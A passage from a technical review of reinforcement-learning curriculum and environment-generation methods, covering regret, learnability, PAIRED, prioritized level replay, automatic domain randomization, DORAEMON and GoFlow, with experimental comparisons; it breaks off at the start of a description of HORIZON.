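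*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of learning progress with mostly impossible tasks. The learner, a small language model, plays a text game in which it picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, and 80% of the 25,000 goals are impossible, for example because the instruction is to grow a plant and there is no water. Only 0.1% of the goals involve growing a carnivore, which takes at least ten actions.

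A generator that tracked progress separately for each goal never led the learner to master the carnivore goals. The 500,000 training episodes, spread evenly, would allow only 20 attempts per goal. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to predict success from the text of a goal, and it measures progress as the difference between current and older predictions. A result on one goal therefore changes the estimates for similar goals, and a single lucky episode matters less. With MAGELLAN, the learner reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category.

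MAGELLAN still depends on random exploration, which begins at 100% of episodes and falls to 20%. The game has about 20 million goals, 92% of which are impossible. Gaven and colleagues reduced that share to 80% for their experiments because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find any progress. A competing generator that used goals grouped by hand learned faster because it chose one of five groups at random before choosing a goal. All the impossible goals were in one group, so they made up 20% of its random draws instead of 80%.

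## 2020–2026: rewarding the generator for regret or learnability

Learning progress appears only once the learner's results begin to change. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed scoring each environment by its *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in that environment and the learner's current return. Regret can be high before the learner has made any progress, and it is zero in environments where success is impossible.

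"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" (2020) presents regret as one answer to a general problem, which it calls *unsupervised environment design*. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as wall positions in a maze, and a rule turns the learner's current policy into a distribution over those parameters. Domain randomization is a rule that ignores the policy. Generators that minimise the learner's return or maximise regret also fit the definition.

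In the four-environment example, the best possible returns are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The table also shows *learnability*, the success rate s multiplied by the failure rate 1 − s, which later generators use instead of regret.

| Environment | Best return | Learner's return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
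| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No policy can score in the impossible environment, so the learner's regret there is zero. The hard environment has the highest regret at first. If practice raises the learner's success rate in it to 0.7, its regret falls to 0.3, and the medium environment then has the highest regret.

The average regret is still linear in the training distribution q, so at any moment the best q contains a single environment. Variety has to come from the generator switching environments as the learner improves, or from a term added to the objective that rewards variety.

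### PAIRED's two learners

Nobody knows the best possible return in most environments. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second learner. The *protagonist* is the learner that the researchers want to train, and the *antagonist* is on the generator's side. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds an environment.
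2. Both learners play several episodes in it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist update to raise this estimate, and the protagonist updates to lower it.

In an impossible environment, the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero, so the generator receives no reward. If quicker solutions bring higher returns, the generator receives the most reward for the easiest environment that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not.

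Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best return instead of its average because they found that this reduced noise. This choice also rewards the generator when neither learner is better. Suppose that both learners have the same success rate s and that the antagonist makes two attempts. Its best return is then 1 − (1 − s)² on average, or 2s − s². Subtracting the protagonist's average return of s leaves s − s², which is the learnability. The reward is therefore highest for environments that both learners solve half the time. With four attempts, the peak moves to a success rate of about 0.37.

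PAIRED guarantees that the protagonist has a *minimax regret* policy, one with the lowest possible worst-case regret, at the end of training if two conditions hold. Training must reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the generator and antagonist must also be unable to do better against the protagonist by changing their strategies together. The two then act as one player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, so the guarantee follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

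Every policy has zero regret in impossible environments, so, unlike under the maximin rule, these environments have no influence on this worst case. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax regret policy does too. The result requires the gap between the returns for success and failure to be larger than the variation within either group.

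In the maze experiments, only PAIRED kept increasing the length of the routes its learners could solve. In the hopper experiment, PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible even after the cap on its forces was removed.

### Entropy bonuses and imitation

The guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, which training may not reach. PAIRED's generator is also hard to train. According to Mediratta and colleagues, it must set more than 169 parameters of a maze before it receives any reward, while the learners' abilities keep changing. They found that the generator's entropy often collapsed, leaving it with a narrow set of designs. In one maze task, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

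The published settings for PAIRED gave no reward for entropy, so Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus for the generator and both learners. They also tried *behavioural cloning*, in which the protagonist imitates the antagonist, to keep the protagonist from falling behind as it had in car racing. The table shows average success on 12 test mazes after training in mazes with 25 blocks.

| Method | Test mazes solved |
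|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With cloning only | 18% |
| With entropy bonus only | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust level replay | 64% |

Entropy was clearly the main problem in these mazes, since imitation helped only when combined with the entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. In car racing, the best version combined this bonus with cloning in both directions and beat level replay on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the breadth of the training distribution, because the learners also received the bonus.

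An entropy bonus can let impossible environments back in. If the generator maximises average regret plus α times the entropy of q, the best distribution has the same form as in self-paced learning with a uniform target:

q(z) ∝ e^(regret(z)/α)

With α = 0.5, the four probabilities are 0.11, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.09. With α = 0.1, the hard environment has a probability of 0.98. The impossible environment is always the least likely of the four, but a wide prior may contain many impossible environments. If they make up 80% of the prior and every other environment has a regret of 0.5, about 60% of training episodes are impossible at α = 0.5, compared with under 3% at α = 0.1. How broadly a generator can sample environments without producing too many impossible ones therefore depends on the solvable share of the prior, as it does under LSDR's penalty.

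### Replaying random environments

Jiang and colleagues showed that a system can do without a trained generator. They built on Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which draws environments at random and stores those with the highest scores. Each episode is one of two kinds:

- **New.** The program draws a random environment, runs the learner in it and calculates a score. A high enough score earns the environment a place in the store.
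- **Replay.** The program picks a stored environment, favouring high scores and those the learner has not played recently. It trains the learner there and updates the score.

In ordinary PLR, the learner trains on both new and replayed environments. Jiang and colleagues proposed a robust version that trains only on replays and uses new environments just for measurement, much as LSDR uses its draws from the prior.

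They arrived at this change through theory. If a fraction p of training episodes comes from a regret-maximising store and the rest are random, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to

2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − p)

where B₊ and B₋ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. Training only on replays reduces the excess to zero, again provided that training reaches an equilibrium.

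PLR has no antagonist, so it must estimate regret another way. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) takes the highest return the learner has achieved in an environment and subtracts the return the learner predicts as it plays. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which results exceed the learner's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

Robust PLR performed well with either estimate. In the maze tests, PAIRED trained for 3 billion steps, and Robust PLR surpassed its results well before completing 250 million. On 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, Robust PLR scored significantly higher than ordinary PLR despite training on half as much data. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the random draws with PAIRED's generator. The combination beat PAIRED, but on the racing tracks it did worse than plain random sampling. In these tasks, selecting from random environments was therefore more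 effective than learning to build them, although it depends on the random draws including useful environments.

### What the regret estimates measure

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these scores measure regret. They used JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting walls and senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. They ran the best policy trained with PLR in 2,500 environments, chosen so that success rates from 0 to 1 were equally represented. True regret falls as the success rate rises, but both estimates correlated positively with success rate, at 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for positive value loss.

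Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the learner's predictions are to blame, because a robot that sees only part of the map cannot judge its chances well. This could favour mastered environments. Suppose, for example, that success gives a return of 1 and that the learner predicts a return of 0.85 everywhere. MaxMC then assigns 0.15 to every environment the learner has ever solved, however reliably it solves it, and −0.85 to every environment it has never solved.

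The correlations come from a single policy, but the stored environments show the same problem throughout training. Their average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02, about the same as for random draws. The learner already succeeded in 84% to 97% of its attempts at them, so it had little left to learn from most replay episodes.

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, measures success rates directly. Its default version works as follows:

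1. Draw 5,000 environments at random and run the current policy in each for 2,000 steps without training.
2. Calculate s(1 − s) for each environment and keep the 1,000 with the highest values.
3. Train for 50 updates, taking half the environments from this set and half at random.
4. Discard the set and start again.

The environments it selected had an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. To compare the resulting learners, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random environments and made sure each was solvable. The table shows how many environments each kind of learner solved at least 90% of the time. ACCEL extends PLR by also making random edits to stored environments.

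| Training method | One robot | Four robots | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability sampling | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |
| Random sampling | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |

With four robots sharing a map, both replay methods did worse than random sampling. With one robot, the differences were consistent but involved only a few hundred environments. Learners trained by learnability sampling almost always solved 70 environments that learners trained by random sampling almost never solved, and no environments showed the opposite pattern.

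The extra measurements add little training time because the simulator can run thousands of environments in parallel. Training with one robot took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random sampling and 84 for robust PLR. The method would be much less attractive with a slower simulator.

An experiment by Rutherford and colleagues helps to separate the value of regret as a score from the quality of its estimates. They scored each environment by the learner's failure rate, 1 − s, and drew only from solvable environments, where this closely matches true regret. These learners did about as well as those trained on learnability. When the researchers included unsolvable environments, the same score no longer matched regret and performed poorly, because it ranked those environments highest.

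Sampling equally from all environments with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 also beat the replay methods in two tasks, but by a smaller margin than sampling by learnability. Learnability's advantage therefore comes partly from excluding environments that the agent always or never solves, and partly from favoring middling success rates.

### When most combinations are unsolvable

The random environments in JaxNav were mostly solvable, and the learner soon mastered most of them. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, studied a setting where most random environments are unsolvable. Their method, ATLAS, chooses both a maze and a task to carry out in it, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. A task may need an object that the maze does not contain, or a key that lies behind the door it opens. When they drew mazes and tasks independently, only 2.7%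 of the pairs were solvable.

A learner trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. Learners trained with Robust PLR and ACCEL, both adapted to store whole pairs, solved most of them. The solvable share of the stored pairs rose to nearly 100% during training. When 2.7% of random pairs are solvable, finding 1,000 solvable pairs takes about 37,000 draws, but the learner never trains on the rejected ones.

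Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then restricted each task to objects present in its maze, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Random sampling now matched the curricula, solving about 92% of their hand-designed problems. The curricula improved by only 1 to 3%. This is strong evidence that the scarcity of solvable problems had caused the earlier failure, since the learner and the kinds of task were otherwise the same.

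It may also explain why regret estimates look useful here and poor in JaxNav. A score that favours environments the learner has solved is a good filter when 97% of the draws are impossible, but when most draws are solvable, it fills the store with environments the learner has already mastered.

Restricting the tasks to available objects required knowledge of the domain. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, instead used examples to keep the generator producing useful tasks. Their learner had to find a goal in a grid where green moss was more common near the goal and orange lava was more common far from it. Random generation also produces grids with the reverse pattern. Those grids are solvable, but a learner trained on them learns to go the wrong way in grids with the intended pattern.

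DRED starts with 512 reference grids that follow the pattern. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to compress each grid into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Training the autoencoder approximately minimises KL(p‖q) with the reference distribution as p, the same argument order as in LSDR. To make new grids, the generator takes the lists for two reference grids, picks points between them and turns each point into a grid. A new grid can enter the store only if the learner has solved it at least once, and generated grids enter the training mix gradually.

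On 2,048 unseen grids that followed the pattern, DRED's learner earned 1.2 times the return of the next-best method. On 448 unusual layouts, it succeeded twice as often as the next-best method, and on grids nine times larger, it solved three times as many. Some of this advantage comes from information that random sampling, robust PLR and ACCEL did not have. But DRED also beat two methods that trained only on the 512 reference grids, so the new grids helped too. A version that randomly edited the reference grids, without the neural network, came second.

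Garcin and colleagues attribute the weaker results of competing methods to a shift in the training distribution. In the video game *Miner*, for example, they compared uniform sampling with a method that favoured levels where the learner's predictions were inaccurate. With the second method, the learner did just as well on the mix of levels it trained on, but worse on the full set of training levels. Adding more levels did not raise its test scores. A generator can avoid both easy and impossible environments and still train the learner for the wrong distribution.

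### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Even exact regret can lead to a useless curriculum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. Each maze is solvable on its own, but no policy can reliably solve both. The best a learner can do is guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

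Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will always choose the T-mazes. The learner already guesses as well as possible in the T-mazes, and it never practises in the ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve. Its policy still satisfies the minimax regret guarantee, because the worst-case regret of 1 cannot be lowered. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

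Learnability has a similar weakness. A learner that guesses at the fork succeeds half the time in each of the two T-mazes, so both keep the maximum learnability of 0.25 throughout training. The same applies to any task whose outcome depends on luck. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that any scoring function may have some version of this problem.

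Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of smaller games:

1. Train the generator and learner on regret until they reach an equilibrium.
2. Fix the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments chosen so far.
3. Remove those environments, along with any that the learner could not tell apart from them.
4. Repeat the process with the remaining environments, changing the learner's behaviour only in new situations.

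They proved that each round preserves the original guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret over the remaining environments. In practice, they run each round for a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when training has reached an equilibrium.

In one test, the learner had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the generator could show or hide the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one, and both were multiplied by ten when the answer was hidden. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained its learner almost entirely with the answer hidden, and the learner failed even when it could see which lever to pull. ReMiDi's learner guessed as well as Robust PLR's when the answer was hidden and chose correctly every time it was visible.

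A test with simulated robots gave a similar result. The generator could set either a walking task or a task that required guessing an arbitrary action. After training, the four-legged robot earned an average walking return of 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to produce it, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every environment. Another is that regret estimates are inaccurate, so the same environments are not selected as consistently. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in each environment, and the researchers could calculate this exactly only because their tasks were simple.

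### Environments without a first success

The scores differ most in environments where the learner currently fails every time. In the next table, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the learner's predictions are assumed to be accurate.

| Score | Success rate of 0.1 | Solvable, no success yet | Past success, now always fails | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
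| Failure rate | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxMC | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four scores, only true regret distinguishes a solvable environment that the learner has never solved from an impossible one. Calculating it requires knowing the best possible return. A path-finding program can find this for a maze, but even estimating it for a simulated robot takes a lot of computation. The learner's failure rate is a good score if a fast, reliable check can exclude unsolvable environments, but otherwise it is the worst of the four.

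MaxMC and learnability exclude impossible environments by requiring a success, so they also exclude hard environments that need a different kind of practice first. MaxMC has the advantage of keeping a record of past successes, so it can bring back an environment the learner has forgotten how to solve, whereas learnability scores that environment as if it were impossible. This advantage depends on accurate predictions, which the JaxNav learner did not have.

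PAIRED can assign positive regret to an environment that the protagonist has never solved, if the antagonist solves it. But the two learners train in the same environments, usually with the same algorithm, so they are likely to fail in many of the same ones. If both fail, the regret estimate is zero, as it is for an impossible environment.

Generators that rely on a first success therefore need a way to make it more likely. In one version of ATLAS, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues started with the simplest problems, which had one room, one object and a single step, and created harder ones only by editing stored problems. On the hand-designed test problems, its learners performed about as well as those whose curriculum began with varied random problems, even though most of the random problems were unsolvable. In ACCEL, smaller edits lowered performance, by about 15% when it made 3 changes at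 a time instead of the main version's 7 to 10, and by about 40% when it made only one.

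## 2023–2026: widening the distribution as far as the learner succeeds

A curriculum that begins with simple problems needs a rule for when to add harder ones. Automatic domain randomization (ADR), which Romac and colleagues tested on their stump tracks, adds them when the learner succeeds at the edges of the current range. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, introduced ADR, and later methods refined it.

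### Testing the edges of a range

ADR keeps a lower and an upper limit for each environment parameter and draws values uniformly between them. Both limits start at the value measured on the real robot, so training begins with one environment. The program mixes ordinary training episodes with tests of the limits:

1. Pick a parameter at random, fix it at its lower or upper limit, and draw the other parameters as usual.
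2. Run the learner and store its score under that limit.
3. When a limit has enough scores, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit inward.

Akkaya and colleagues measured breadth as the entropy of the distribution divided by the number of parameters. For uniform ranges, this equals the average logarithm of their widths, so an increase of 0.69 means the ranges have typically doubled. They trained policies to turn a block in a robot hand to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

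| Training ranges | Entropy per parameter | Average successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.348 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 32.0 |

Breadth alone may not explain the rise, because the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power. The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on the hand-set ranges and the one trained on the large ADR ranges, since both trained for the same time with the same settings. The ADR ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide, and the policy trained on them had about five times as many successes.

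Widening the ranges gradually also helped. The researchers trained new policies from scratch on ranges fixed at the widths ADR had reached. Policies learned more slowly on wider ranges, and an ordinary ADR run improved faster than all of them. The researchers suspected that a policy trained on a wide enough fixed range would succeed too rarely to learn at all.

ADR's training distribution is always a box, with one interval per parameter, but the solvable region may have a different shape. Suppose a load and a friction coefficient each range from 0 to 1, and the task is solvable exactly when their sum is less than 1. If the learner has mastered every solvable case and ADR moves a limit outward while the success rate there is at least 0.5, both upper limits stop at two thirds. The box leaves out 22% of the solvable combinations, and 12.5% of the combinations inside it are unsolvable.

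### DORAEMON's required success rate

Tiboni and colleagues replaced the separate edge tests with a single condition on the whole training distribution. Their method, DORAEMON (Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization), looks for the q that solves

maximise H(q) subject to (success rate under q) ≥ g and KL(q‖q_old) ≤ ε

The researcher supplies the required success rate g, the step limit ε and a rule for what counts as success, such as a box ending up within 3 centimetres of its target. Each round then works as follows:

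1. Draw K environments from the current distribution, train the learner on them and record which episodes succeed.
2. Use the same episodes to estimate the success rate under nearby distributions, weighting each success by q/q_old.
3. If the current distribution meets g, move to the highest-entropy distribution within the step limit that is also estimated to meet it.
4. If it does not, find the distribution within the step limit that has the highest estimated success rate. If that one meets g, widen from there. Otherwise, train on it in the next round.

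The last step is a backtracking rule, which is needed because the estimates in step 2 can be too optimistic. The generator needs no data beyond the training episodes. In their comparison, Tiboni and colleagues gave LSDR 20 measurement episodes per parameter at every update, or 260 for a walker with 13 parameters.

For a frozen learner and a q of any shape, the best distribution has the form q(z) ∝ e^(βs(z)), where s(z) is the learner's success rate and β is just large enough to reach g. This is the self-paced formula with a uniform target, with 1/β as the penalty weight. The four-environment example gives:

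| g | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 or less | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At g = 0.5, the impossible environment gets almost as many episodes as the hard one, and at g = 0.9 the generator has collapsed onto the easy one. No value of g in between separates the hard environment from the impossible one, because their success rates differ by only 0.1.

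While the condition holds, impossible environments can make up at most 1 − g of training, because every episode in them fails. But failures in hard, solvable environments count toward the same limit. As with the self-paced floor on average return, the generator spreads training evenly over all the environments where the learner never succeeds, so lowering g increases useful and useless failures in the same proportion.

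Tiboni and colleagues tested g at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on a hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah. DORAEMON kept the success rate close to each value. With g = 0.9, the distribution widened slowly and the policies generalised poorly to the full range. Policies trained with g = 0.5 failed more often during training but generalised better. The researchers used 0.5, the lowest value they tried, in all their other experiments.

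Success can be easier to define than it looks, because lowering the threshold just widens the distribution. In the hopper experiments, an episode counted as a success if its return passed a threshold of 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. With g = 0.5, the median return settled near the chosen threshold, and lower thresholds allowed higher entropy. The average return would have been a worse guide, because a few disastrous episodes in impossible environments can lower it without affecting the median.

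### A slope with a known limit

In one small experiment, the boundary between solvable and unsolvable environments follows from physics. A cart on a frictionless slope has to push against gravity to stay near the middle. If its greatest force is a_max and its weight is F_g, it can hold its place on slopes up to an angle of

ω_c = arcsin(a_max / F_g)

A cart that can push with half its own weight, for example, can manage angles from −30 to 30 degrees, a third of the range from −90 to 90 degrees. The policy does not observe the angle and has to infer it from how the cart has been moving.

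DORAEMON's distributions spread further past the limit when g was lower, so those policies trained on more impossible slopes. At every setting, the policy still learned to balance the cart across the whole solvable range, so the impossible episodes did no visible harm. The task is an easy case, since the solvable slopes form one block around the flat starting point and the same simple strategy works on all of them.

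### Pushing a box with 17 unknowns

Tiboni and colleagues compared DORAEMON with other methods on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs per method. DORAEMON learned faster or reached a higher success rate over the full range, and it always did better than training on a fixed wide range, even when its own distribution ended up equally wide. A version of DORAEMON that used Gaussians, as LSDR does, performed much like the original, so LSDR's limited entropy is more likely due to its objective than to the shape of its distribution.

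In a harder test, a robot arm had to push a box with an off-centre weight hidden inside. The researchers varied 17 parameters, 14 of which were the damping and friction of the arm's joints. They tested each method in 10,000 simulated episodes drawn from the full range and in 30 trials on a real arm.

| Training method | Success in simulation | Average distance from target | Successes on the real arm |
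|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 15.06% | 11.7 cm | 4 of 30 |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 21.0 cm | 0 of 30 |
| ADR | 30.45% | 8.3 cm | 8 of 30 |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 8.3 cm | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 66.57% | 3.2 cm | 18 of 30 |

The difference in simulation between DORAEMON and LSDR is large. On the real arm, 18 successes against 14 could easily be chance.

Training on the fixed wide range probably failed because an untrained learner almost never met an easy environment. High joint friction makes it hard to move the box at all, and the chance that all 14 joint parameters fall in the lower halves of their ranges is 1 in 16,384. ADR, LSDR and DORAEMON all started near the low end, where the arm could begin to learn. DORAEMON's policies succeeded in two thirds of draws from the same wide range, so at least that much of it was solvable, and impossible environments cannot explain the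 failure.

DORAEMON's advantage over careful manual tuning may be smaller. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies trained with DORAEMON performed about as well as policies trained on uniform ranges that the researchers had tuned by hand, but DORAEMON did not require that tuning.

### Success holds while coverage falls

On the walker and a simulated swimmer, success over the full range rose, peaked and then declined. The same happened in the box-pushing task as the distribution approached uniform. The best policies came from an intermediate stage, and the researchers reported those for every method, so the table shows peak rather than final performance.

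Tiboni and colleagues thought that harder or unsolvable environments had probably destabilised training on the walker and the swimmer. For box-pushing, the success rates imply that at most a third of the range was unsolvable, so either that was enough to harm training or something else contributed.

Backtracking is one candidate. When the success rate drops below g, the generator shifts towards the environments where the learner succeeds most. This has the same effect as the success reward in the four-environment example, but with a limit on each step. Suppose the learner in that example gets worse, and its success rates fall from 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0. To keep the average success rate at g = 0.5, the generator must raise the share of the easy environment from 0.39 to about 0.75. The learner then practises less in the medium and hard environments and may forget more.

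In one walker run, the entropy of the training distribution fell from 9.93 after 5 million steps to 8.46 after 15 million, while DORAEMON kept the success rate near 0.5. Without backtracking, the success rate fell below the requirement as the distribution widened. Backtracking kept the rate on target but did not reliably improve success over the full range. The researchers suspected that the generator sometimes moved back into an easy region and that the policy then forgot what it had learned elsewhere. The success rate on q alone would not have revealed this problem.

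### GoFlow's flexible distribution

DORAEMON gives each parameter its own independent Beta distribution, so, like ADR, it has difficulty with a solvable region cut off along a diagonal. Curtis and colleagues addressed this with GoFlow, which generates environments using a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that passes a draw from a simple distribution through a series of reversible transformations. The resulting distribution can have several separate peaks, and the likely values of one parameter can depend on the value of another. Because each transformation is reversible, GoFlow can still calculate the exact probability density of any environment.

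GoFlow adjusts the flow to increase

E[ J_z(π) ] + α H(q) − β KL(q_old‖q), with z drawn from q

The first two terms reward high returns and breadth, and the third slows changes. Because the old distribution comes first in the divergence, the third term mainly penalizes abruptly dropping environments that the generator has been using. Once q stops changing, this term has no influence, and the best distribution is again proportional to e^(J/α). In the four-environment example with α = 0.5, the impossible environment keeps 9% of the episodes, as it did under self-paced learning. GoFlow is therefore no better than self-paced learning at distinguishing hard environments from impossible ones. Its advantages are the shape of its distribution and its measurements from across the whole range, which detect successes far from where it is training.

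A two-dimensional test illustrates both. An agent has to guess its position from readings that are accurate only near certain points, so the solvable region consists of separate patches, and the centre of the range may lie outside all of them. Of the learned distributions, only GoFlow's took on the shape of the patches.

Curtis and colleagues then compared the methods' coverage on six simulated tasks, with five runs per method. To measure coverage, they drew 4,096 environments uniformly from the full range and counted those where the policy's return passed a threshold.

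| Method | Cart-pole | Ant | Quadcopter | Quadruped | Humanoid | Gears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Fixed wide range | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| ADR | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| LSDR | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| DORAEMON | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GoFlow | 13.8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 27.4% | 3.5% |

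GoFlow has the highest average coverage in every environment tested, though its lead on the humanoid is within the variation between runs. Its lead is clearest on the quadruped, where its coverage is more than three times that of any other method.

In the gears task, a robot has to push a gear onto a shaft without knowing exactly how it is holding the gear. On a real arm, the GoFlow policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, the policy trained on a fixed wide range in 6, and the DORAEMON, LSDR and ADR policies in 5 each. If the GoFlow and fixed-range policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in GoFlow's favour would still occur about 15% of the time. The grip also varied much less in the real trials, by at most 1 centimetre along one axis, whereas in simulation it could shift by up to 5 centimetres along two axes and also rotate. That may be why the fixed-range policy succeeded on the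 real arm after scoring 0.0% in simulation.

GoFlow's higher coverage sometimes came with a lower average over the worst tenth of returns. On the ant, this average was 198 for GoFlow, 362 for the fixed wide range and 368 for LSDR. On the humanoid, it was 377, 657 and 533 respectively. GoFlow also trailed both methods on the quadruped, but it did best on the other three tasks. Much of the worst tenth may come from environments that no policy can solve, where policies can still differ in how badly they fail. Training on such environments can evidently teach a robot to fail less badly, which a count of successes does not measure.

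### Why the two comparisons disagree

DORAEMON performed best in Tiboni and colleagues' experiments, where the fixed wide range did badly, but in Curtis and colleagues' experiments the fixed wide range had higher coverage than DORAEMON on three of six tasks. Several differences between the set-ups can explain the conflicting results.

ADR and DORAEMON both begin with a narrow distribution, which Curtis and colleagues placed at the centre of the range. If the learner cannot succeed there, neither method has successes to build on. For DORAEMON, every estimated success rate is zero, so backtracking has no direction to follow. In the row for a fixed environment at the centre, coverage is 0.1% or less on three of the six tasks, which shows how often this was a problem. ADR's coverage stays within two percentage points of that row on every task, which suggests that its ranges hardly widened. Tiboni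 and colleagues, by contrast, centred their simulated ranges on each robot's normal values and moved the starting point for box-pushing to where the task was easier. An easy start had also made ADR work on the stump tracks.

Tiboni and colleagues varied the walker's torso mass by a factor of seven, while Curtis and colleagues varied the quadcopter's mass by a factor of 2,000. Curtis and colleagues deliberately chose ranges so wide that policies could cover only a small part of them. As they scaled up the ranges for the ant, the other methods lost coverage quickly, and GoFlow lost it more slowly.

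A flow can follow an irregular solvable region, but this cannot fully explain GoFlow's lead. The ant and quadcopter tasks each vary only one mass, so they have no dependencies between parameters to capture. GoFlow's lead on those tasks more likely comes from sampling the whole range.

None of GoFlow's six tasks had more than five parameters, whereas box-pushing had 17. With 17 parameters, a training distribution that covers half of each parameter's range contains only one in 131,072 uniform draws, so GoFlow might have too few useful measurements. Tiboni and colleagues blamed a similar problem for LSDR's results on box-pushing.

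**Tuning and reporting.** The two groups' settings for g overlap only at 0.5. Tiboni and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, while Curtis and colleagues tried five values from 0.005 to 0.5, with one run for each. Tiboni and colleagues reported the best policy found during training. Curtis and colleagues reported final coverage, which puts a method at a disadvantage if its results decline late in training. Each group also had more experience with its own method.

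The two studies also used different learning algorithms, SAC in the earlier one and PPO in the later one, but this probably mattered less. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and a third algorithm on 18 tasks with five fixed levels of randomization. No algorithm had a consistent advantage. Whether more randomization helped depended on the algorithm, the task, the level of randomization and how far the test conditions were from normal.

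The two studies suggest that how far a generator can safely widen the distribution depends on how much of the range is solvable and where the solvable part lies. In box-pushing, at least two thirds of the range was solvable and the learner started inside that part, so a generator could widen almost to the full range before performance declined. On the quadcopter, no method covered more than 1% of the range. If the true solvable share is close to 1%, a uniform distribution would waste about 99% of episodes, and a generator that starts at an unsolvable centre would waste all of them.

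### Undoing a failed expansion

DORAEMON can retreat to an easier distribution, but the learner keeps whatever damage the harder one has done. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, restored the learner too. They trained a four-legged robot to walk while varying seven groups of physical properties, including motor strength, body mass, outside pushes, ground contact and centre of mass. Their curriculum widens one group at a time:

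1. Propose a wider range for the group and train on it.
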